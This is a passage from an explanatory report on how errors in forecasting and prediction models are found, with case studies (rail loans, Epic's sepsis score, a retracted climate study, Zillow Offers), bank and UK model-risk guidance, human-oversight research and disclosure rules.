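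The inflation error was only part of the cause, because a committee of officials had also departed from the model's results. The committee cut FirstGroup's loan requirement from £252 million to £190 million, partly because the bid already included £10 million of equity, and asked Virgin for £40 million when the calculations showed that Virgin needed no loan. The published guidance did not allow for this discretion, so Virgin would have had grounds to complain even if the arithmetic had been right.

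### A sepsis score and the doctors it followed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics reduce the risk of death. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. The model was proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test.

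In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

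At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the alerts turned out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Ward staff could see the false alarms, but the 1,709 missed cases were hard to recognize as model failures because no alert appeared on the screen. A doctor who suspected that the model performed poorly would still have needed thousands of records to measure its error rate.

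Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the threshold to their own needs, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases. It would not change the AUC, which compares patients' scores with each other rather than with a threshold.

Part of the gap between the two sets of figures may come from timing. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon but has a low score until 2 p.m., when a doctor suspects an infection and orders tests and antibiotics. The model takes account of these orders, so the score jumps. An evaluation based only on the patient's highest score will count this as a success, although the doctor already suspected an infection before the alert. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many evaluations of such models are done at the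 patient level in this way.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how much this matters. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had apparently recognised the illness, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* gives the range of outside results for the first version as 0.47 to 0.83, so this is the lowest. Results vary with the hospital and with how researchers count, so a hospital that read only one of these studies could have formed a very different opinion of the model depending on which one it read.

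The workload also depends on which alerts staff respond to and how soon sepsis must follow. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one who developed sepsis during the stay. If they responded to every high score, they would have had to make 109 examinations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

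Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These figures are much better, but most alerts can still be false when few patients have sepsis. The study reports many alerts, a low share of them correct, and large differences between institutions, and it advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients. Those tests would need to separate scores from before and after treatment began, or they could confuse the two again.

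Nobody knows how many patients the first version harmed. Doctors had already recognised many of the 1,709 sepsis cases it missed, so that count overstates the harm. The 843 sepsis cases it flagged also overstate the benefit, because only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183, 7% of all the sepsis cases, were the patients the alert could have helped most.

### Uzbekistan in a climate projection

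In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* on the economic effects of climate change. They used past data to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth in individual regions, then projected those effects forward. They calculated that by mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, world output would be 62% lower by 2100. According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics said this was roughly three times similar earlier estimates.

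Central banks soon used the Kotz study. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for banks. Its fifth set of scenarios used the study's relationship between climate and growth, and raised the projected loss of world output in 2050 from 2–5% to 7–15% (NGFS, 2024).

The error was in the figures for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the original numbers came from United Nations reports, and that someone converted them into local currency at the wrong exchange rate. The conversion used the market rate instead of purchasing power parity, which allows for differences in prices between countries. From 2000 the figures came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so the series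 jumped between 1999 and 2000.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a United Nations report gives a region's output per person as $1,000 at purchasing power parity. That is 100,000 som at the correct rate of 100 som to the dollar, but 300,000 at a market rate of 300. If the market rate is used and the national agency reports 100,000 som for the following year, output appears to have fallen by two-thirds even though it did not change.

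A few such figures can change the result of a very large analysis. Suppose economists have 1,000 yearly growth rates, half from years that were 1°C warmer than usual and half from years that were 1°C cooler, and growth was really 3% in all of them. These data show no effect of temperature. Now suppose that in ten of the warm years, the switch between sources makes output appear to fall by 67%. Average growth in the warm years becomes

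(490 × 3% − 10 × 67%) / 500 = 1.6%

The economists would conclude that each extra degree lowers growth by 0.7 percentage points, and the whole effect would come from 1% of the data. A small drop in growth adds up to a large loss over several decades.

### The critiques and the retraction

The economists Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reran the analysis and published their critique in August 2025, nearly 16 months after the study appeared. When they left out Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, a figure reported in Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto*, and was again consistent with earlier research.

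A second critique concerned the uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had underestimated it. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so they don't provide independent evidence. If each pair of n regions has a correlation of ρ, the regions are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 14 regions with a correlation of 0.5, that is 14 / 7.5, or fewer than two. After what Schötz considers a proper correction, the study's results were no longer statistically significant.

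Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that straddled a change of source, added a control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The two teams' recalculations gave very different impressions of how much had changed:

| Projected loss | Original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| World output in 2100, high emissions (critics, without Uzbekistan) | 62% | 23% |
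| Income at mid-century (Kotz and colleagues, median) | 19% | 17% |
| Income at mid-century (Kotz and colleagues, likely range) | 11–29% | 6–31% |

The rows cover different dates. The critics also removed a country's data but kept the original method, while Kotz and colleagues repaired the data and changed the method. The institute gives a single before-and-after figure for the data repair and the new controls together, which doesn't show the effect of the repair alone. It reports that leaving out Uzbekistan changes the revised result less than it changed the original. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still doesn't account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

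*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility and planned to submit a new version for peer review. They maintained that the damage by mid-century is substantial, exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, and falls hardest on poor regions that have emitted little. Their critics don't dispute that climate change is costly, and a loss of 23% of world output would be enormous.

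The NGFS had warned users in August that the study was under criticism. On the day of the retraction, it explained which outputs were unaffected, including its short-term scenarios and most results that cover only the shift to cleaner energy (NGFS, 2025). It also promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. The cost to banks is hard to estimate because they use these scenarios alongside many other inputs, and the NGFS presents the scenarios as illustrations of plausible pathways.

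Openness made the discovery possible but not quick. Peer reviewers had examined the paper before publication, and people had accessed it more than 300,000 times by the time it was retracted. Very few readers of a paper rerun its analysis. Those who reran this one had a good reason to look closely, because the result was three times larger than expected.

### Zillow's houses: a fault or a miss?

Zillow, an American property website known for its automatic estimates of home values, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It used its models to predict what each house would sell for a few months later, made the owner an offer, repaired the house, and resold it. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032.

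In October 2021 Zillow stopped making new offers on houses and blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its house-buying business, and lay off about a quarter of the company's staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million, because it had bought many for more than it now expected to sell them for. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million in 2021. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

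On this account, Zillow's forecasts missed because prices rose unusually fast during the pandemic and then rose more slowly. A sound model can fail to foresee that change. Barton pointed out that the misses had gone in both directions, with some earlier houses selling for more than predicted.

The size of the loss shows that the misses had a common cause. The write-down was about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter. Random misses would nearly have cancelled out. If a typical miss were $20,000 per house, the average over 9,680 independent misses would usually be within a few hundred dollars of zero (20,000 / √9,680 ≈ $203). But the common cause could be either a change in the market or a fault in the system, so this calculation doesn't settle the dispute.

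Sellers' choices about which offers to accept could also have contributed. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000, and the model values five at $290,000 and five at $310,000, so its average error is zero. If Zillow offers each owner the model's figure and owners know what their houses are worth, only the five with the high offers accept, and Zillow overpays by $10,000 for each house it buys. This would count as a model error, even though the fault is in how the company uses the predictions and a test of the model against sale prices across the whole market would reveal no bias. Real sellers often accept a little less for a quick sale, which would make the effect smaller.

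Some former employees and shareholders blame management. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had fallen behind its targets and begun a push, known internally as Project Ketchup, to buy more houses that year. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers raised offers above the algorithm's prices to attract more sellers, and that they limited pricing staff's power to overrule the figures. If so, the staff best placed to notice that the offers were too high could do little about them.

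Comparisons with competitors help only partly. Opendoor, which ran a similar business, had no comparable loss in late 2021, which is evidence against the idea that no company could have coped with that market. But a year later, when prices fell, Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter. An investigator would need the model's raw predictions, Zillow's offers, and the sale price of each house to separate the explanations. If the raw predictions were accurate and the offers were too high, the additions would be at fault. If the predictions were consistently too high while prices were still rising, a fault in the model would be more likely.

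### Who found the errors, and what they needed

| Case | Who or what revealed it | Time before it came out | Known cost | Did opacity delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail loans | Outsiders: PwC, after a losing bidder sued | About 7 months | At least £50 million, mostly from the cancellation | Probably. Bidders never saw the model. |
| Sepsis score | Outsiders to Epic, at a hospital that used the model | At least 2½ years, counting from the first data in the Michigan study | No total; 1,709 of 2,552 cases missed at one hospital | Probably, though the test needed only scores and records. |
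| Climate projection | Outsiders who reran the analysis | Nearly 16 months | No total; central-bank scenarios need revising | Little. The study was open, but few people reran it. |
| Zillow Offers | Outcomes: expected sale prices fell below what Zillow had paid | Months | $304 million write-down, $881 million loss for the year | Unclear, as is the fault itself. |

Nobody in the table found an error by recognising that a single output was wrong. AXA Rosenberg is the only case in which a builder is known to have found the error first, when an employee compared two versions of the risk model. People outside a system sometimes noticed a symptom. Virgin knew that it didn't understand how the department had arrived at the loans, but its complaints led to the discovery only because a court case forced the department to have its own calculation examined.

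Opacity seems to matter less when outcomes arrive in time to check the forecasts. Wong and colleagues could measure the weakness of the sepsis score without seeing the formula, because the hospital knew within days which patients had developed sepsis. Nobody could wait to check a projection for 2049 or to see whether a rail company defaulted in its tenth year, so someone had to go through the data or the calculation itself. Zillow's outcomes arrived within months and made the loss obvious, but outsiders couldn't determine the cause because they couldn't see how the company had set its prices.

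### Errors that nobody found

These cases are a poor guide to how often systems go wrong, because they are known only because somebody found a problem and then had to or chose to make it public. The rail competition was subject to an official audit, Zillow had to inform its shareholders, and the other two cases were reported in scientific journals. A private company that finds a costly bug in its ordering system can fix it without disclosing it.

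The known cases also overrepresent faults with conspicuous results. Suppose that, of 100 faults, 50 produce conspicuous results and 50 produce plausible ones. If people eventually find 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, the record will contain 40 faults from the first group and two or three from the second. About 94% of the recorded faults would then have conspicuous results, compared with half of all faults.

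Something similar may have happened with the climate projection, whose surprising size attracted scrutiny. If the Uzbek figures had pushed the result towards the earlier estimates instead of away from them, economists would have had less reason to rerun the analysis, and the error might still be there. The rail error could also have gone undetected if the losing bidder had been less determined.

Bearpark and colleagues did not systematically check the rest of the data, as Il Bo Live notes, so Uzbekistan may not be the only problem. Other researchers use the same collection of regional figures. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, for instance, replaced the regional data for Uzbekistan with national data after the critique. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Roger Pielke, a frequent critic of climate-damage research, reports a similar break in the figures for Honduras in another published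 study. When the data source changed in 2001, recorded output in 14 regions jumped by between 76% and 395%. Pielke calculates that removing those 14 data points, out of more than 20,000, cuts the study's $28 trillion loss estimate by a third. This is one critic's reanalysis, and it includes other, debatable objections, but anyone with the data can check for the jump.

It is sometimes possible to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two people check the same model independently. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person has found half of the first person's faults. If that is also their success rate overall, 15 is half of the total, so there are about

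20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults

Together the two checkers have found 25 faults, which leaves around five to find. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method works only if every fault is about equally easy to find. Both checkers will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither checker would ever notice, such as a table of figures that both wrongly assume to be in today's prices.

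## Which organisational safeguards catch errors that users miss?

A planner sees one forecast at a time and usually does not see the code, the forecasts for other stores or other planners' doubts. An organisation can assign someone to review all of these. Seven common safeguards help, and some would catch a given fault weeks before others. Regulators and governments recommend most of them but have published little evidence of how many errors they prevent.

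### One conversion bug and seven safeguards

Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its promotion calendar. The old calendar sent the model each promotion's uplift as a percentage, 50. The new one sends a fraction, 0.5, and nobody changes the code that reads it. The forecast for a promotion week should be

400 × (1 + 50/100) = 600

but the model now calculates

400 × (1 + 0.5/100) = 402

In a week without a promotion, the uplift is zero in either unit, so the forecast is right. The new calendar goes live in week 1, the first promotion runs in week 5, and planners see each forecast a week ahead.

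| Safeguard | Errors it suits best | When it could reveal the conversion bug |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Models nobody checks, or use outside a model's range | Never by itself |
| Independent validation | Code and design errors | Before week 1 |
| Rival model run in parallel | Faults in one model or version | Week 4 |
| Log of overrides | Wrong inputs and missing events that users notice | Week 4 |
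| Monitoring of outcomes | Drift and bias | Week 5 or later |
| Named owner | Faults that fall between two teams | Never by itself |
| Protected reporting route | Faults that some people know about and others hide | As soon as one person knows |

A model inventory lists the models an organisation uses, with their purposes, versions and inputs. If it records that a sales forecasting model reads the promotion calendar, the team replacing the calendar knows to retest that model. Nobody would find a bug by reading the inventory, but once somebody has found one involving the calendar, the inventory shows which other models read the same calendar, such as one that plans warehouse shifts.

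Independent validation could find the bug first, but only if the validators run an old promotion through the whole system and compare the forecast with what the store sold. They would get 402 for a week with sales of 600. The model would pass if they only checked whether multiplying an average by an uplift is a sensible way to forecast sales. It would also pass if they tested the calendar and the model separately, since each works as its own programmers intended. Even a test of the whole system could miss the bug if the validators chose weeks at random. If one week in ten has a promotion, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten random weeks include none.

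A rival model forecasts the same sales separately, and somebody investigates large disagreements. The rival can be as simple as a rule that repeats the sales from the last promotion. In week 4 that rule would forecast about 600 against the main model's 402, and the gap of a third would be visible before any lorry left. The chain could also keep the old version of its model running for a few months and compare the two, which is how an AXA Rosenberg employee found a missing conversion. This check would miss the error if the rival read the new calendar through the same faulty code, because it would also forecast 402.

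### What the override log and the sales figures would show

A log of planners' changes can reveal that a forecasting error affects many stores. Some planners will remember the promotion in week 4 and raise the vanilla forecast from 402 to 600, but each corrects only one store's order and doesn't know that the other stores have the same problem. Suppose planners normally raise about 10 of the 200 vanilla forecasts by more than a quarter, and this week they raise 60. Someone reading the log can tell that something is wrong with the system and correct the other 140 orders. But someone has to read it before the lorries leave, and the log won't reveal the error if every planner accepts 402.

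Monitoring compares forecasts with outcomes and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a set limit. In this case it could easily fail, because a store that sells out of its 402 tubs will record sales of 402, however many more customers wanted. The chain would also have to monitor how early the freezers emptied.

Suppose instead that the stores have spare stock and sell 600, so the forecast is off by 33%. If ordinary weeks have an average error of 8% and one week in ten has a promotion, the overall average is

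0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 33% = 10.5%

A 15% limit on the overall average would not trigger an alarm, but a separate limit for promotion weeks would catch the bug after one promotion.

Tight limits bring back the problem of false alarms. Suppose the errors in sound promotion forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, and the chain sets the limit at three standard deviations, or 30%. The error in a sound forecast will then exceed the limit about once in 370 times. A chain promoting 1,000 products in 200 stores makes 200,000 such forecasts, so about 540 sound ones would set off an alarm. Setting one limit for each product's average across all the stores would produce far fewer alarms and would still catch this bug, which affects every store.

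### Who has to act, and who is free to speak

Once somebody has noticed the problem, the calendar team can truthfully say that its fractions are correct, and the model team can truthfully say that its code worked for years. A named owner who is responsible for the whole forecast, from the calendar to the order, can't pass the problem to another team. The owner also needs the authority to stop the system or switch back to the old calendar. Without it, they could be blamed for errors they had no power to correct.

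A protected reporting route lets people report a fault to someone outside their chain of command without risking their jobs. It matters most when a manager wants to hide the fault, as at AXA Rosenberg, where the model's creator told staff to keep quiet. It doesn't help people who don't know there is a fault to report.

### What US bank regulators kept and what they loosened

Banks have had formal guidance on most of these safeguards for years. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of losses from decisions based on models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

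The agencies kept the core of the old guidance, as the consultancy Management Solutions notes in *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. Validators still examine whether a model's design makes sense and compare its output with real outcomes, and banks still monitor models in use. The agencies also kept "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. The agencies still want banks to validate vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. If a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been validated, they suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely.

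They loosened several other parts.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex methods only. Simple arithmetic, as in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it don't count. |
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
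| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the guidance may also matter to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it relies on many models or very complex ones. Large banks are not obliged to follow the guidance, since the agencies promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

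The narrower definition could leave out faults like the conversion bug, because multiplying an average by an uplift and dividing by 100 are both simple arithmetic. A bank might therefore validate two complex models thoroughly and never examine the few lines of code that connect them. The agencies do ask banks to consider how models interact, which should lead a careful validator to those lines. SR 11-7 was more direct because it included a step called process verification, in which staff check that every component works as designed and that the input data are still accurate. SR 26-2 has no such separate step, though a bank could do the same work as part of its monitoring.

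### The missing request for information on AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a neural network that predicts loan defaults but not to a language model that writes a sales forecast. The bank has to decide for itself which controls suit the language model. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the agencies for leaving these decisions to bankers, especially for AI agents.

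In the notice that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The request does not appear in the OCC's *2026 news releases* up to 18 November or its *2026 bulletins* up to 13 November. The FDIC has published its own request, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

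On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" following an executive order. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework sets no new requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

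Another law firm, Ballard Spahr, explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks' Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) why the OCC thinks ordinary validation may not be enough for these systems. They can give different answers to similar prompts, and an outside supplier may change the underlying model. A system can also cause harm without any technical fault. The OCC therefore suggests controls such as circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a limit. If an AI agent ordered the ice cream itself, a circuit breaker could hold back any promotion order smaller than sales in the last promotion. That would stop the order for 402 tubs even if nobody knew about the bug.

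### The AQuA Book's four roles

The British government's guidance grew out of the failed West Coast rail competition. The failure led to a review of government models by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, and the first AQuA Book followed in 2015. A team of 15 revised it, as one of them describes in the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). The new edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles:

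- The commissioner asks for the analysis, sets out what it is for, and agrees to the approach.
- The analyst designs and carries out the analysis and checks it.
- The assurer reviews those checks, adds others if necessary, and reports errors to the analyst.
- The approver examines the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may fill several roles on a small job, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer. The US agencies are less strict about structure, holding that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises it. A separate assurer is not checking their own work, but may still miss the same errors as the analyst if they accept the analyst's list of tests.

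All government analysis needs some checking, but the Government Analysis Function wants the amount to match the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do. New methods and analysis that heavily affects the public need more checking. Reused work may need fresh checks to confirm that the original method and assumptions suit the new purpose. That advice would have applied to the rail loans, which staff calculated with a model built for a different scheme. If staff have too little time for proper checks, they should say so in a written statement that goes with the results.

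A rough calculation shows the reasoning behind proportionate checking. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost £1 million, and an assurer finds 60% of such faults. The check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × £1,000,000 = £60,000 on average. If the same fault would cost only £2,000, the check saves £120, which might not pay for an hour of the assurer's time. But few organisations know how likely a model is to contain a fault or what share of faults their assurers find. Staff may also judge a model harmless because they haven't yet found the fault in it.

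### Checking a black box without opening it

The revised AQuA Book has new sections on black-box models. It counts most AI models among them, and also commercial models whose makers keep the workings secret. The risk assessment stays the same, but since an assurer can't follow the calculation, more depends on the design and on checking the output. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to:

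- test the model on data they did not use to build it
- consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour
- decide in advance when to retrain the model
- have experts in the subject examine the output

It also suggests that the commissioner receive regular reports on the model's "health", which could reveal drift.

Several of these checks would catch the conversion bug. An assurer can run an old promotion through a neural network and see that it outputs 402 without reading the network's weights. Expert examination is less dependable, because 402 looks normal to anyone who isn't thinking of the promotion.

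Some departments have additional safeguards. The tax authority has a small team that independently reviews a sample of its most important models. The energy department trains staff to find faults by having them practise on a deliberately sabotaged model.

### The Bank of England and Canada

The Bank of England's guidance, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. It is stricter than SR 26-2 about ownership, because each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk. Under the guidance, banks should also consider applying the principles to rule-based calculations that affect important decisions, and these could include the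 arithmetic that SR 26-2 excludes.

Canada's financial regulator published guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally supervised banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. An international bank could therefore have to treat a language model as a model in Canada even though the American guidance excludes it.

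### Do the frameworks reduce errors?

None of these four frameworks comes with a measurement of how many errors it prevents. The US agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry, and the British team cites feedback from users. These are reasonable sources of advice, but they don't show whether organisations that follow a framework have fewer faulty models than similar organisations that don't.

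Counting reported errors would not show which safeguards work, because the count also falls when an organisation stops looking for errors. An organisation that starts validating its models properly will find faults that had been there for years, so its count will rise as its models improve.

A single case can show that an error got through a framework's checks, but not how many other errors those checks stopped. The Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25, and its quality checks missed the mistake. The department had worked under the AQuA Book for years and had developed the self-assessment that other departments use to rate their own checking. It then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility and learning openly from the mistake.

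The evidence for the individual safeguards is a little better, because simple logic shows that some of them can work. If somebody runs an old promotion through the system and compares the result with past sales, the conversion bug will show. But nobody has measured well how often people in real organisations run the right test, notice the result and act on it.

### Can a human reviewer be the safeguard?

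Many organisations also rely on a person to approve each output, and laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of some systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues against relying on such oversight. It examines 41 policies and finds that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments mostly show that people do this badly, even when they see an explanation.

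Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may feel safe adopting a poor algorithm because a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that person, who had little chance of catching the error. A planner who approves 500 forecasts in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, but if one of them is the 402, the record will still show that a human approved it.

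The usual reply is that oversight could still work if it were better designed, even where badly designed oversight has had poor results. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) say an overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. The OCC's list is similar. As Ballard Spahr summarises it, a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity, and clicking an approval button may not count as meaningful oversight. The planner with 58 seconds lacks capacity, which the chain could fix by sending only unusual forecasts for review.

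Green and the critics both want oversight to be tested, and they disagree mainly about how often it would pass. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions, but would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then be able to review the agencies' case.

The supermarket could run a simple test by planting 20 faulty forecasts among a month's real ones, without telling the planners which they are, and removing any that get through before the orders go out. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If the planners catch 14 of the 20, their hit rate is 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly range from 46% to 88%. The supermarket would also have to count the sound forecasts they rejected.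 The planted faults should resemble real ones, since a planner who catches an order for 40,000 tubs may still approve one for 402.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also try to make reviewers think harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can simply accept a system's advice. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

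People relied less on wrong advice under cognitive forcing than when they received the advice with an explanation. But cognitive forcing did not eliminate overreliance, and it helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that lets its staff choose the design they like best may end up with the least protective one.

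Two later studies looked at whether people should give their own answer before seeing the system's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. This fits the apartment-price experiment, in which the disadvantage of clear models disappeared when people estimated the prices first.

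Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback in the other study, *Who Goes First?*, which tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had committed to. The sample was small, but the participants were professionals doing a task close to their normal work.

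Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how good the system is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts are faulty, and that making planners forecast first has these effects:

| | Sees the forecast at once | Makes own forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty forecasts rejected, out of 50 | 15 (30%) | 25 (50%) |
| Sound forecasts rejected, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |

The planners catch ten more faulty forecasts but reject 19 more sound ones. Forecasting first is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty forecast costs at least about twice as much as rejecting a sound one, before counting the planners' extra time. The chain could reduce that time by asking planners for their own forecasts only in promotion weeks, when they are most likely to know something the model has missed. In week 4, a planner who had just written down 600 would find it hard to overlook a forecast of 402.

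## What must be disclosed about a forecasting model, and does disclosure help?

If the supermarket's model comes from a software firm, a planner who doubts the forecast of 402 tubs may need facts that only the firm has, such as whether the model detected a promotion. Some laws require firms to disclose such facts, mainly in medicine and in decisions about individuals, but they don't cover ice cream orders. A short label describing the model might help a user catch a wrong input. Finding a mistake in the code usually takes someone who has the code or the data, and a reason to examine it.

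| Measure | Who receives the information | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software that clinicians can check | Clinicians | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| US label for predictive tools in health records | Clinicians and hospitals | In force until 28 December 2026, then withdrawn |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Adopted, but the duties start in December 2027 or in 2028 |
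| Federal Reserve stress-test models | The public | Published for comment; no change to banks' capital buffers through 2027 |
| UK lists of business-critical models | The public | Government policy, not a statutory duty |
| Model cards | Anyone | Voluntary |

### Software that a clinician can check

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information to support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. If the software meets the other conditions, its maker can therefore avoid FDA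 review by disclosing enough for clinicians to check its recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out what disclosure the agency thinks is enough to meet the legal test. The guidance isn't binding, and software makers can meet the test in other ways.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | Errors a clinician could find with it |
|---|---|
| Intended use and intended patients | Use outside the model's range |
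| Required inputs and how to obtain them | Wrong inputs |
| How the developers built and tested the model, and on what data | Use on patients unlike those in the tests |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected values for this patient | Data errors in the case at hand |

Only the last row concerns a particular patient, and it may be the most useful. For example, a program that estimates the risk of bleeding from a drug might assume a normal kidney test when a patient's result is missing, and display a risk of 3%. A doctor who sees only "3%" can't tell that the program made this assumption. If the screen adds "kidney test missing, normal result assumed", a doctor who knows that the patient is on dialysis will discount the figure. None of the four items would reveal a bug in the code that combines the inputs.

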